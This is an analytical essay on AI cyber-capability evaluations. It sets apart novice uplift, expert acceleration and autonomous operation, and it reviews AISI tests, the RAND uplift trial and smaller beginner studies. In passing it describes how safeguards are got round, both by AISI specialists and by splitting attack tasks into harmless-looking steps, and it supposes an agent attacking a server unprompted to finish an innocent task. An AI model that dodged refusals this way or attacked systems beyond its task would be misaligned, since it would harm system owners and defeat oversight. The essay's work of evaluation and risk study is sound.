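# Novice uplift, expert acceleration and autonomous operation: three claims about AI and cyberattacks

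## What cyber evaluations test

A cyber evaluation tests what an AI system can do in an attack on computers, or how much it helps a person carry one out. AI companies and governments run these tests on new models, and officials use the results to judge how dangerous a model is. One of the main testers is the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has studied more than 30 leading systems. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published on 18 December 2025 (UK government, *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, 2025), AISI reported that it had tested the first model able to complete expert-level cyber tasks, which typically require more than ten years of human experience.

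Readers can draw three different conclusions from a cyber evaluation result. The first is novice uplift, where a model enables an untrained person to carry out an attack that used to be beyond them. The second is expert acceleration, where a skilled attacker finishes sooner by using a model for the slow parts of the work. The third is autonomous operation, where a model carries out a whole attack without human intervention.

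AISI tested something narrower than any of these. A model worked alone on separate tasks, and AISI normally ran each task ten times and counted the successes. No novices or experts took part. AISI does run experiments with people, and the same report describes one in biology, where the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus were 4.7 times as high for non-experts who used frontier models as for a group that had only the internet. The cyber chapter contains no such comparison. The models also had not completed a whole attack. On a simulated network with nine stages, they were getting better at the easiest of the first three stages but still mostly failed at the other two.

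The expert-level finding also describes peak skill, meaning the hardest thing a system has done at least once. For apprentice-level tasks AISI gave a success rate (50% on average, up from just over 10% in early 2024), but for expert-level tasks it said only that a model could complete at least one. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that two newer models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, have since done better, and by May 2026 were succeeding nearly every time on the longest tasks in AISI's narrow test suite. However high a score is, which of the three conclusions it supports depends on how the test works and how much of an attack it covers.

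### The stages of an attack

Security specialists describe an attack as a chain of stages. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues, 2025) uses a seven-stage version from the defence company Lockheed Martin: reconnaissance, weaponization, delivery, exploitation, installation, command and control, and actions on objectives. For example, a small criminal group might plan to attack an accountancy firm of twenty staff with ransomware, which is software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can demand money for the key.

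The group first chooses which firm to attack, a decision that has little to do with hacking. It wants a firm that can pay, can't work without its files and probably has nobody watching its network at night. It also needs rented servers, web addresses and payment accounts that don't lead back to its members.

The technical work starts with reconnaissance, in which the group collects staff names and looks for machines that the firm has left open to the internet. In weaponization the group prepares the malicious program, and in delivery it sends the program to the firm, perhaps as a false invoice in the bookkeeper's inbox. Exploitation happens when the bookkeeper opens the file and the program uses some weakness to run. Installation lets the program survive a restart. Command and control is the link back to the group's server, through which a member can look around the network and find the shared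 drive and the backups. In the last stage, actions on objectives, the group copies the client files and encrypts the originals.

It still has no money. Somebody must negotiate with the owner, who may be bluffing about having backups or waiting to hear from an insurer, and somebody must launder the payment so that the group can spend it. Neither job is hacking, and the seven stages stop before both. A ransomware group that can't do them earns nothing, however good its technical work. (A spy service that only wanted the client files could skip them.)

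The false invoice is only one way attackers get in. Among large organisations, 88% of incidents began with an attack on a public-facing application, phishing, the misuse of a valid account or an attack on a remote-access service. The figure is from the annual report of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), as summarised in ITPro's *'AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had'*.

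AI can in principle help at any stage of an attack, and people have tried using it at every stage. Rodriguez and colleagues drew on more than 12,000 recorded attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, which ranged from looking up a target organisation's staff to finding sensitive documents in large stores of data. They also found that evaluators focus mostly on exploitation and often overlook reconnaissance, evasion (staying hidden) and persistence (keeping access).

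### Agents, harnesses and safeguards

Most of these tests evaluate an agent, a language model that uses software tools over many steps. A model by itself only produces text. Software called a harness or scaffold lets it run commands, read the output, keep notes and try again. Scores therefore depend on both the model and the harness, and a low score may just mean that the tester built a poor harness. When AISI spent two weeks improving the harness around one leading model, the model's success rate on a set of development tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The best harness also reached a 25% success rate with only about 13% of the computing budget that an unoptimised one needed.

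Safeguards are the refusals, monitoring and access limits that developers use to prevent misuse. Testers measuring a model's capabilities often have them switched off, as AISI did in its December 2026 tests of OpenAI's newest models. A score from such a test indicates what an attacker could get from the model after defeating its safeguards, or from an equally capable model without any.

AISI has found a way around the safeguards of every system it has tested, but the effort required varies widely. Its specialists tested two models released six months apart, and needed 10 minutes to get answers about biological misuse from one and more than 7 hours from the other. AISI expects a novice would take far longer. Open-weight models can be downloaded and run privately, so users can cheaply remove the refusals, and no company monitors how they use the model.

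### Four kinds of evidence

The simplest test is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, a self-contained security puzzle. The organiser hides a string of characters, the flag, behind some weakness, and whoever recovers the string solves the task. The agent works alone and a program can check the answer, so marking takes little effort and is hard to dispute. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* reports that AISI's current set of narrow tasks has 70 items at four levels of difficulty. They include finding vulnerabilities, taking programs apart to see how they work, and breaking into websites.

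Results depend heavily on which challenges are included. Rodriguez and colleagues gave an experimental version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 50 unpublished challenges, and it solved 11: both of the most basic, 4 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and 1 of 12 hard ones. Someone could truthfully report that this model solves hard challenges, even though it failed 11 of the 12. The International AI Safety Report (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a starker case, in which an AI system placed in the top 3% of a high-school-level competition but then solved none of the challenges in a professional one.

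A CTF task leaves out nearly all the conditions of a real attack. It is built to have a solution, no defender is watching, wrong attempts raise no alarm, and the agent can keep trying until its budget runs out. AISI also sorts its tasks by how long a human expert would need, which gives a better sense of scale than a count of flags, but the longest takes only 12 hours. ITPro's *AI is getting better at security* notes that the tasks cover only some of the capabilities that a real attack requires.

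A cyber range restores some of the surroundings by simulating a computer network on which an agent can attempt an attack of many steps. One of AISI's ranges, The Last Ones, imitates a company network with about 20 machines and has 32 steps, which AISI thinks would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. An agent succeeds if it reaches the last step, but testers usually also report how far it got. A range is much closer to an attack than a CTF task is, because the agent has to decide what to do next and can't treat each weakness as a fresh puzzle. But it still covers only part of an attack. Help Net Security describes the ranges that AISI was using in May 2026 as tests of what an agent does after it has gained initial access, so they don't test the false invoice or anything before it.

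AISI's earlier ranges had a route to the goal that the builders had planted, which is an old complaint about such tests. *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes AISI's newest range, Zero Energy, as having no intentional route. It tests whether models can discover an attack path in a network whose security design had been reviewed by specialists. The agent's goal was to take administrative control of the Windows systems in a fictional company's research division, and two OpenAI models did so in every completed run.

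Defenders were still mostly absent from the range. The machines ran automated protection software, but there was no security team, human or AI, to respond to an alarm, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). An intruder who scans machines and tries out ideas leaves traces that a defender could notice, but on a range like this those traces have little consequence. A mistake in the network's setup also let the models start from a better position than AISI had intended. A real attacker would have to gain that first access and then avoid or outpace whoever was watching, as AISI's researchers acknowledge in a passage Mathur quotes in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. The test could also understate the threat. AISI pointed out that a human steering the agent might have improved the results, and it didn't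 measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

To measure how much an AI system helps people with cyber tasks, researchers need a human uplift study. They give one group access to the system, withhold it from another, and set both the same tasks. Participants with access do the tasks themselves and use the AI as an assistant. Researchers then measure the difference between the groups, because people who do well with the AI might have done just as well without it. The choice of participants matters as much as the choice of tasks, because researchers can learn little about professionals from a study of beginners, and vice versa.

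Uplift studies have their own gaps. The participants are volunteers working legally on a practice target, so they don't risk prison and usually nobody is defending the network. They may have only a few hours, while a real attacker would have months. Bengio and colleagues report that earlier uplift studies in biology had small samples and possibly unrepresentative participants, and went out of date quickly as models improved. I see no reason why cyber studies would not have the same problems.

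Reports of real attacks are the only evidence in which the defenders, the noise and the risk of arrest are all real. The attackers choose which AI to use, and success means an actual theft or outage. For example, Folha de Pernambuco's *Reino Unido registra aumento de ataques cibernéticos orientados por IA desde setembro* reports that the NCSC has observed a significant increase in AI-assisted attacks since September 2026. Attackers took agent software designed for authorised security testing and used it against services exposed to the internet, and some organisations suffered outages or breaches. The weaknesses they exploited weren't new, but in the NCSC's view attackers could now work more quickly and persistently, at low cost.

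Data on real attacks lack a comparison, because nobody can observe what the autumn of 2026 would have been like without AI. Bengio and colleagues point out that a rise in recorded attacks may partly reflect better detection. Investigators often can't tell how skilled an attacker was, or how much of the work the attacker did by hand. Failed attempts and undiscovered successes mostly go unrecorded. AI companies can see more because they have logs of what users typed, but only on their own services, so they can't see what an attacker does with an open-weight model on a private machine.

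### Who the attacker is

Whether any of this evidence is alarming depends partly on who would be using the AI. Four tiers of attacker are enough for most purposes. A novice can't program and relies on what others have published. A technically able non-specialist, such as a software engineer or a data analyst, can write and fix code but has never broken into a computer system. A professional criminal group has specialists, often including someone who handles negotiation and money. A state team is salaried and has time, secret tools and little fear of arrest at home.

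The bottom two levels are easy to confuse. AISI's lowest difficulty label for tasks is "technical non-expert", which its glossary describes as a novice, though the example it gives is a data analyst or engineer. Someone who has never opened a command line is a level below that. The top of AISI's scale is an individual veteran, with no level for a state team, which may employ many veterans and can wait a year for the right opening.

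Each tier also has a different baseline, meaning what the same attacker could do without the AI system being assessed. (In AISI's biology and chemistry results, "expert baseline" instead means the score that human experts got on the same questions.) The accountancy firm's attackers might already have working ransomware, in which case a model that writes more of it gives them very little. For a novice, the baseline is the internet plus ready-made tools, which now include AI tools that Bengio and colleagues report finding on sale in underground marketplaces.

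The baseline also changes as open-weight models improve. The Decoder reports that in mid-2026 AISI put the best open-weight models four to seven months behind the leading closed ones in cyber capability. A study that compares a new closed model with the internet alone will therefore overstate how much the model adds, because an attacker could already have got some of that help from a free open-weight model.

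## The three claims defined and told apart

A researcher could measure novice uplift as the difference between novices' success rates with and without AI, expert acceleration as the ratio of the times experts take with and without it, and autonomous operation as the success rate of an AI system working alone. These measurements come from different experiments, so a model can do well on one and score zero on another.

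### Three quantities

The formula for novice uplift is:

P(success, novice with AI) − P(success, novice with internet and existing tools)

Suppose that 2% of novices can break into a practice network using a search engine and free hacking tools, and 10% can do it when they also have an AI model. The uplift is 8 percentage points. Ratios are harder to interpret because the gain they imply depends on the starting rate. The odds ratio of 4.7 from AISI's biology experiment would raise a 1% success rate to about 4.5%, but a 30% success rate to about 67%.

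The result also depends on which AI tools the baseline includes. If novices succeed 5% of the time with no AI, 15% with a free open-weight model and 20% with a new model, the new model adds 5 points over a baseline that includes the free model and 15 points over one without AI. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses a baseline without generative AI. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* that most companies compare a new model with current ones. They object that this can gradually make intolerable risks seem normal, because each release is only a small step beyond the last. A company deciding whether to release the new model needs the 5-point figure, but an official who wants to know how much AI has changed the threat needs the 15-point one.

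Expert acceleration is:

expert time without AI ÷ expert time with AI, at equal quality

A result of 2 means the expert needs half the time with AI, and a result below 1 means the AI slowed the expert down. Only the expert's working time counts. If an agent runs for nine hours overnight and the expert spends one hour setting it up and reading the results, the time with AI is one hour. Equal quality means the same target, the same chance of success and the same risk of detection.

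The ratio should also cover the whole operation. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) rated a model Medium risk if it made operators sufficiently more productive on key tasks, such as developing a known exploit into an attack, and gave a time saving of more than 2x as an example. But if that task takes up a fifth of an operation, halving its duration saves only a tenth of the total time, an acceleration of 1.11.

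Autonomous operation is:

P(success) with zero human interventions after a person sets the objective

An intervention is any human input that changes what the agent does next, such as a hint, a new password or a restart when it gets stuck. Testers should report the success rate and how often people intervened. They should also report what the objective contained, because an expert could do the hard thinking in advance and write it into the instructions. Under OpenAI's 2023 levels, a model could reach High by carrying out an operation alone when "provided with a detailed strategy", but to reach Critical it had to devise a novel strategy itself from a high-level goal.

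*CYBERSECEVAL 3*, a study by Meta researchers (Wan, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2024), took all three kinds of measurement on one family of models, Llama 3. It recruited 62 Meta employees, half experts in offensive security and half technical staff from other fields. Each had an hour to attack a practice target without a language model, then an hour to attack a different target of similar difficulty with Llama 3 405B as a chatbot. With the model, the non-experts completed 22% more phases of the attack and took about nine minutes less on each. The experts completed 6% fewer phases and saved less than two minutes on each. None of these differences was statistically significant.

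By the formulas' stricter standard, the non-experts had zero uplift for the whole attack, because none of them completed every phase in either hour. They did get further on average with AI. The experts saved a little time, but this doesn't count as acceleration because they also completed less. To test autonomous operation, the team ran Llama 3 models alone against a Windows server 85 times, and every attempt to exploit a weakness failed. These models are long out of date, but few other teams have measured beginners, professionals and unaided agents separately.

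### What each claim would change

The number of attacks in a year is roughly the number of capable attackers, times the hours each works, divided by the hours an attack takes. For example, 1,000 attackers who each work 1,000 hours a year and need 50 hours per attack would carry out 20,000 attacks.

With 1,000 professional attackers at the start, the total number of attacks doubles if novice uplift adds another 1,000 people who work at the same rate, or if expert acceleration lets the original 1,000 work twice as fast. But the attacks would be different. Newcomers would mostly attack targets that a beginner can reach, and the police would have 1,000 more people to find. Faster professionals would use the skills they already had, so well-defended targets would see more attacks too.

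With autonomous operation, an attack takes almost no human hours, so the number of attackers and the length of their working day no longer limit the number of attacks. Computing power, money and suitable targets still do, as does any step the agent can't perform, such as laundering a ransom. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, similarly says that human-assisted attacks depend on an operator's expertise and availability, while a fully autonomous system could work on many targets at once without stopping.

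### Cases from before modern AI

People built tools with each of these effects long before language models existed. Exploit kits helped novices. Criminals could rent one called Blackhole, which appeared in 2010. The renter sent web traffic to a page that ran the kit, which checked each visitor's browser for known weaknesses and used one to install the renter's malware. The renter didn't have to understand the exploits. Somebody who could already write exploits gained much less, though some skilled groups rented kits for convenience. The operation still needed people to find the traffic, choose the malware and make money from the infected machines.

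Automated bug-finding tools mostly helped experts. American Fuzzy Lop, which the security researcher Michał Zalewski released in 2013, feeds a program huge numbers of slightly altered inputs, keeps the ones that reach new parts of the code, and records any crashes. An expert can leave it running overnight and skip weeks of searching by hand. A beginner using it gets a folder of crashes but doesn't know which ones matter or how to turn one into an attack.

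Worms attacked without human direction. In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a program that guessed passwords and exploited flaws in common Unix software, then copied itself to the next machine and repeated the process. It spread to thousands of computers, and Morris couldn't stop it. Writing it took rare skill, and releasing it didn't make anyone else a capable attacker. There was some expert acceleration, since Morris didn't have to break into each machine by hand. Unlike an AI agent, the worm could only repeat the methods its author had given it.

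Someone can also write a kit that lets beginners make worms. In 2001 Jan de Wit, a 20-year-old Dutchman, used another person's kit to make the Anna Kournikova worm, which spread around the world by email. Nobody had to direct the worm, and de Wit needed little skill to make it, but he depended on the kit's author.

### Four hard cases

Suppose a chatbot teaches a beginner to hack over three months, and the beginner then attacks without it. This is still novice uplift, even though the attacker is no longer a novice and isn't using AI, because the formula sorts people by their starting skill. A fair comparison group would also get three months, with books and online courses, and some of them would learn too. An hour-long test like Wan and colleagues' would miss most of this effect. Some of their non-experts felt they learned faster with the model, but everyone used it in the second hour, so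 practice from the first hour could explain part of any improvement.

An agent might succeed only in a harness that an expert spent 200 hours building. If nobody intervenes after setting the objective, the agent's run counts as autonomous operation, and testers should describe the harness when they report the result. Novices gain nothing until somebody publishes or sells the harness. Whether the expert gains depends on how often they reuse it. If the harness cuts the work on each operation from 50 hours to 5, the first operation takes 205 hours instead of 50, but 100 operations take 700 hours instead of 5,000, which is about seven times faster. Wan and colleagues warned that attackers with deep security knowledge might get more out of Llama 3 than the researchers did with their simple set-up.

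An agent that needs one expert correction a day doesn't qualify as autonomous. It might succeed 80% of the time with the corrections and never without them, and testers should report both figures. It does offer expert acceleration, possibly a huge amount. If each correction takes 15 minutes, one expert could supervise up to 32 agents in an eight-hour day. A novice couldn't supply the corrections and so would gain little, unless the agent only needed someone to restart it. Jackson and colleagues describe a similar case, in which Anthropic found that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used AI to execute 80–90% of the tactical operations in a spying campaign, with some human intervention.

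The definitions fit the last case least well. An agent attacks although no human wants it to, perhaps because breaking into a server is the quickest way to finish an innocent task. Without a human attacker, researchers have nobody whose chances or working hours they could compare. A successful attack is evidence that the agent can operate autonomously, but the formula starts from an objective that a person set, and here the person had asked for something else. A test in which the agent is told to attack also can't measure how often it would attack unprompted. In its 2026 framework, Google puts cyberattacks under misuse, meaning harm by people who exploit a model's capabilities, and deals separately with misalignment, where one concern is that a model could get around basic oversight.

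### Whether one claim implies another

None of the three claims implies either of the others. Each of the six possible inferences needs an extra premise.

| Evidence for | Doesn't establish | Unless |
|---|---|---|
| Novice uplift | Expert acceleration | the AI helps with work that also takes experts a long time |
| Novice uplift | Autonomous operation | the AI can do everything that the novice did |
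| Expert acceleration | Novice uplift | the AI also supplies the skill and judgement that the expert brought |
| Expert acceleration | Autonomous operation | no step remains that needs the expert |
| Autonomous operation | Novice uplift | novices can obtain and direct the agent, and would often have failed without it |
| Autonomous operation | Expert acceleration | setting up and checking the agent takes less time than it saves, at equal quality |

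A very large acceleration is easily mistaken for autonomy. If AI takes over a share *f* of an expert's work and the rest takes as long as before, the acceleration is 1/(1 − *f*). Taking over half the work makes the expert 2 times faster, 90% makes them 10 times faster and 99% makes them 100 times faster. In each case, the attack still can't finish without the expert. Jackson and colleagues report that the AI company Magic set one of its danger thresholds at a tenfold cut in the cost to a malicious expert of finding new vulnerabilities or breaking critical infrastructure. A model could pass that threshold even if every operation still required the expert.

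The inference from autonomous operation to expert acceleration is the closest to valid. An expert who can hand a whole operation to an agent should save time, but how much depends on the agent's reliability. Suppose the operation takes *T* hours by hand, setting up the agent and checking its work takes *s* hours, and the expert does the job by hand whenever the agent fails. If the agent succeeds with probability *p*, the expert's average time is *s* + (1 − *p*)*T*, which is less than *T* only when *s* is less than *pT*. For a 20-hour operation with 2 hours of setup and checking, the agent has to succeed more than 10% of the time to save time on average. At a 60% success rate, the average drops to 10 hours, so the expert works twice as fast. This assumes that a failed attempt leaves the target as easy to attack as before, which is doubtful if the agent set off an alarm.

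Inferring novice uplift from autonomous operation is riskier, partly because novices may already be able to carry out the attack. If 90% of novices succeed without the model, it can't raise their success rate by more than 10 percentage points. The first version of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework*, from 2024, had a level for models that could fully automate opportunistic attacks on poorly defended organisations. Google explained that individuals with limited expertise could already carry out such attacks, but it was concerned that automation would make them cheaper and more numerous. It had a separate level for models that enabled an amateur to carry out sophisticated and severe attacks, such as disrupting critical national infrastructure.

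The security-testing company Irregular connects autonomy with novices in *CyScenarioBench*, a working draft about a test made of multi-stage attack scenarios. The draft claims that the capabilities a model needs to run a campaign nearly alone also enable it to guide minimally skilled users through one. This might be true, but guiding also requires the model to explain each step and notice when the user has misunderstood, and the user has to carry the step out. A test in which the model works alone doesn't measure any of this.

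The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) relies on a similar inference. Beam's developers gave their model 50 CTF challenges from the same company, and the report argues that the autonomy and end-to-end difficulty of the challenges made the score a meaningful proxy for "cyber-offensive uplift". It adds that a strong score is "necessary but not sufficient" evidence of real-world uplift. A strong score is indeed not sufficient, but it isn't necessary either, because a model that fails every challenge on its own could still explain the one step that a person was stuck on.

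The word "uplift" causes some of the confusion, because people also use it for an improvement over an older model. In *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (2026), Amazon says it is worried about a model that significantly lowers the barrier to entry for attackers. Its evidence includes a "7.5% performance uplift" over the earlier Nova 1.0 Pro on Cybench, a set of CTF tasks. The rest comes from other automated benchmarks and from expert red teams, who probed the model for dangerous abilities. Neither method compares novices who have the model with novices who don't.

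### Earlier versions of the division

The closest earlier version comes from Rodriguez and colleagues at Google DeepMind, who listed three risks in March 2025: "capability uplift", which lets more people launch sophisticated attacks; "throughput uplift", which increases the scale and speed of attacks; and "novel risks from autonomous systems". They concluded from their tests that AI at the time mainly added speed and scale, and didn't yet give attackers breakthrough capabilities.

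Their categories are broader than the three claims. Throughput uplift counts attacks regardless of who launches them, so it covers a novice who sends ten times as many phishing emails, an agent that attacks ten firms at once, and an expert who works faster. Their autonomous category includes automated reconnaissance and automated social engineering, which are only parts of an attack. They also proposed measurements for estimating how far AI cuts the cost of attacks, including how long AI takes on a task compared with a human or a non-AI tool, its success rate, and how much expertise the user still needs. Testers might infer that expertise from how complicated the prompts have to be.

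Others had divided the subject differently. In December 2023 OpenAI put acceleration and autonomy on a single scale, with models that speed up operators at Medium and models that carry out operations without human intervention at High. It covered less-skilled attackers mainly in its reasoning, noting that people of many skill levels could use an advanced exploit once a model had produced it. A month later the NCSC organised its forecast by type of attacker, from highly capable states down to opportunistic criminals with novice skills. In 2025 it predicted that, in the near term, only highly capable states would be able to use AI's full potential in advanced operations. Wan and colleagues distinguished between enlarging the pool of attackers and improving the abilities of existing ones, and treated autonomous attacks as a third risk.

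Irregular explains why beginners and professionals need separate tests. It observes that experts mostly use language models to speed up their work, while non-experts increasingly rely on them to plan, troubleshoot and coordinate the steps of an attack. This is a comment on recent incidents, not an experimental result, but it fits the definitions. A test that only times people on a task they can already do would measure the help that experts get, since they already have a plan. It would miss most of the help that non-experts get, since they may not know what to do next.

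Company thresholds have since become less specific about skilled attackers. The Frontier Model Forum finds that its members have converged on two thresholds, non-expert uplift and autonomous attack, and that they generally don't discuss highly skilled groups, although those groups may be able to do the most harm. Microsoft is a partial exception, since its Critical level includes a model that enables a well-resourced expert to develop and execute novel strategies against hardened targets. OpenAI has dropped its twofold productivity measure, and Jackson and colleagues could not establish why. They also complain that thresholds often don't specify whether a novice or an expert is using the model.

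Some companies now combine several claims in one level. According to OpenAI's explanation in late 2025, a model could reach its High level by developing working attacks on previously unknown flaws in well-defended systems, or by meaningfully assisting with complex intrusions. Google has replaced its separate levels for autonomy and amateurs with a single "cyber uplift level 1", which a model reaches when its help with high-impact attacks would add expected harm on a severe scale. The definition doesn't specify who receives the help, so if Google announced that a model had reached this level, readers wouldn't know whether it was worried about beginners or professionals.

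## Evidence that AI helps unskilled people attack

The best direct evidence on novice uplift is a randomised trial that AISI commissioned from RAND, a non-profit research organisation. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports the trial, which found no clear sign that AI helped people complete a whole attack, though novices did somewhat better with it on the easiest one. A smaller study found that novices got further into simple attacks with AI-written code. Reports also describe real attackers who relied on AI and seemed to have little skill, but nobody knows what they would have managed without it.

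### The RAND trial

RAND ran the trial between September 2025 and January 2026. The 157 participants ranged from novices to technical people, some with a background in cybersecurity. Half got AI tools, and the other half worked without AI as the control group. The tasks covered network operations, breaking into operating systems, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. They formed three attack chains of differing difficulty, each a series of questions leading up to a complete attack.

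The models were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by part of the same team, reports that participants had eight hours and used the models as chatbots. A chatbot could explain a technique or write a script, but the participant had to run the script, notice if it failed and describe the problem. The trial's baseline didn't include free open-weight models.

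On the easiest chain, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among technical participants. On the two harder chains, nearly everyone failed with or without AI. Aguirre and colleagues say their estimates of uplift in chain completion were generally not statistically significant.

AI may also have saved time. Among participants who completed a challenge, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI than without it, and technical participants were 1.4 times faster, but neither difference was statistically significant. These figures are hard to interpret because they exclude everyone who failed. If AI helped some weaker participants finish, they probably finished slowly, which would make the AI group look slower. The 1.4 figure also does not measure expert acceleration, because the trial's participants were below expert level.

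Novices gained most on the first questions in the chains. RAND calls this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, or the motivation to carry on, rather than a boost on every task. This barely raises the completion rate if the later steps stay just as hard. Suppose an attack has five steps and a novice has a 50% chance of getting past each one. The novice then has a 3% chance of completing the attack. If AI raises the chance on the first step to 90% and changes nothing else, the overall chance rises to only about 6%. RAND therefore recommends that researchers concentrate on bottleneck tasks, where a little help could quickly lead to more successful attacks. It also advises companies to expect attackers who persist for longer.

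The models' safeguards also hindered participants. Half of those with AI had a model refuse to answer at some point, and 40% of that half, or one in five of everyone with AI, needed three or more follow-ups. The trial therefore measured the help people get from models with their safeguards on, and it can't show how much more the same people would have achieved with a model that never refused.

### Reading a non-significant result

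A difference is statistically significant if chance alone would rarely produce one that large. Small trials often fail to reach significance even when the effect is real. Suppose that half of RAND's participants were novices, with 39 in the group with AI and 39 in the group without it, and that 38% completed the easiest chain with AI and 20% without. The 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of true effects that fit the data) for this 18-point difference would run from −2 to +38 points. The data would therefore be consistent with AI giving novices no help or nearly tripling their chance of success.

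A trial of that size would miss a true 18-point effect more than half the time. To detect it four times out of five, RAND would have needed about 95 novices in each group, more people than took part in the whole trial. Biologists have had the same difficulty. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* estimates a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical laboratory task, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

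The comparison between novices and technical participants is weaker still, because both estimates are uncertain. With groups of about 39, the 13-point gap between the two uplifts would have a margin of error of nearly 30 points either way. RAND calls this limited evidence that novices gain more, and says it may reflect the "skill-levelling" seen in other studies, where AI helps the weakest performers most. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) similarly reports that AI-assisted teams had their largest advantage in the lower ranks of a hacking competition.

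The harder chains have a different problem, called a floor effect. When almost nobody in either group can finish a task, both groups' completion rates are close to zero even if the AI helped. For example, a novice who got through half of a chain with AI, instead of a tenth without it, would still count as having failed.

The failures do limit how much AI could have helped people complete the attack, though, because uplift can't be larger than the success rate with AI. For example, if none of 78 people with AI completed a chain, the true success rate would probably be below 4%, and so would the uplift. Very few people of this kind could complete the hard chains with a 2025 chatbot and eight hours, so the trial is stronger evidence against large uplift in completing those chains than in completing the easy one.

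A small uplift might still matter a lot outside the laboratory. A rise of one percentage point in the success rate would be too small to detect in a trial of 157 people, but it would add 1,000 successful attackers for every 100,000 novices who tried.

The trial also does not show what novices could do in late 2026. Its participants had to carry out the model's advice by hand, and an agent removes much of that work. Sperisen and colleagues found that agents using models from early 2026 could solve the same challenges with little human guidance. The trial is still good evidence about the chatbots of 2025, but estimating how much agents help novices requires a new experiment with people.

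### Smaller studies of beginners

Che, Poveda and colleagues tested both models and people in *Script Kiddie Uplift*. A script kiddie is an unskilled attacker who typically runs tools that others wrote. The researchers designed eight attack tasks that a script kiddie might realistically attempt, covering five of the tactics in MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. They then split each task into harmless-looking steps and asked 10 models for help with the steps.

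The models rarely refused, even when they had identified the safety concerns in a separate evaluation. Most wrote functionally complete code, with Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5 and GPT-5 Mini giving the most usable results. This benchmark tests what models produce, so by itself it doesn't measure novice uplift. The researchers had already worked out which steps to ask for, and a novice may not know them. The results suggest that some of RAND's participants could have avoided refusals by asking for one small thing at a time.

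In the human part of the study, 38 novices made 101 attempts at the eight tasks. Those with AI-written code got 0.88 steps further on average than those with only the internet, a statistically significant difference (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71 steps). The group with code also completed more steps in seven of the eight tasks.

A second analysis, which combined the results task by task, was less conclusive. It estimated that a randomly chosen participant with code would do better than one without it 59% of the time, with an interval of 46% to 72%, where 50% would mean no difference. Che and colleagues attribute the uncertainty to having only eight tasks. The study is therefore better evidence that code helped with these attacks than that it would help with other simple attacks.

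Among participants who completed tasks both with and without the code, those below the 60th percentile closed an average of 47% of the gap to the top performers. Che and colleagues conclude that AI lowers barriers for the people who are least capable without it. This agrees with the pattern in RAND's results, but some of the gain could be luck. If participants were ranked by their attempts without the code, the low-ranked group would include some people who had a bad day and would tend to do better on their next attempt anyway.

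The study also counted steps, and getting one step further isn't the same as completing an attack.

*Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) followed one beginner for almost a year. She was a computer science student and one of the paper's two authors. She used an open-source agent framework, CAI, mostly with Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 and Sonnet 3.7. After practising on beginner puzzles, she attempted five capture-the-flag (CTF) challenges from the previous year's Austria Cybersecurity Challenge. The researchers compared her results with a survey of 29 people who had tried the same challenges.

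| Challenge | Competitors who solved it | Their average time | The student with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| CorpoFeed (beginner) | 16 of 18 | 1.8 hours | solved in 7 hours |
| Cyber-Gateway (easy) | 7 of 7 | 0.8 hours | solved in 1 hour |
| Nokia (easy) | 10 of 10 | 2.3 hours | solved in 1 hour |
| KDF_Dream (medium) | 1 of 4 | 3.3 hours | unsolved after 10 hours |
| 60-seconds-to-flag (hard) | 2 of 4 | 7.7 hours | solved in 4 hours |

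She solved four of the five, but nearly everyone who attempted the first three also solved them. Her time on the hard challenge is more impressive, although there were only four competitors to compare her with. CorpoFeed took her so long partly because the framework couldn't use a debugging tool correctly and she had to do a calculation by hand.

The student's result can't be used to estimate uplift, because nobody knows how she would have done without AI. The competitors aren't a control group, because they volunteered for the survey and reported their own times, and many of them used AI too. The student also had about six years of vocational experience operating and engineering computer systems. On the scale of attackers used here, she was a technically able non-specialist rather than a novice.

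Her account of what helped is still useful. Before the study, she didn't know how to start a CTF challenge and found the prospect overwhelming. The agent outlined possible approaches and broke the problem into small steps. By the end, she reported that she could do beginner-level tasks on her own. Her experience fits RAND's idea of onboarding.

Other studies have also recruited "non-experts" who knew a fair amount about computers. Wan and colleagues accepted only volunteers who were familiar with the Linux terminal. This excluded people who had never used a command line, the group officials worry about when they talk about AI giving hacking skills to anybody. Complete beginners might gain more from AI than technical volunteers because they have more to learn, or less because they can't carry out its advice.

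Competition records provide a larger sample but less control. CyLab Academy's *Skill or Shortcut* examines logs from a hacking competition and reports that participants solved some challenges much faster from 2023, and increasingly so through 2025 and 2026. It also reports that more people attempted categories in which novices had rarely succeeded. CyLab Academy considers AI the most plausible main cause. But the logs don't come from an experiment, and they make it hard to distinguish a beginner who understands more from one who gave the challenge to an AI agent. Some participants did use agents in the 2026 competition.

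### Attackers who seemed unskilled

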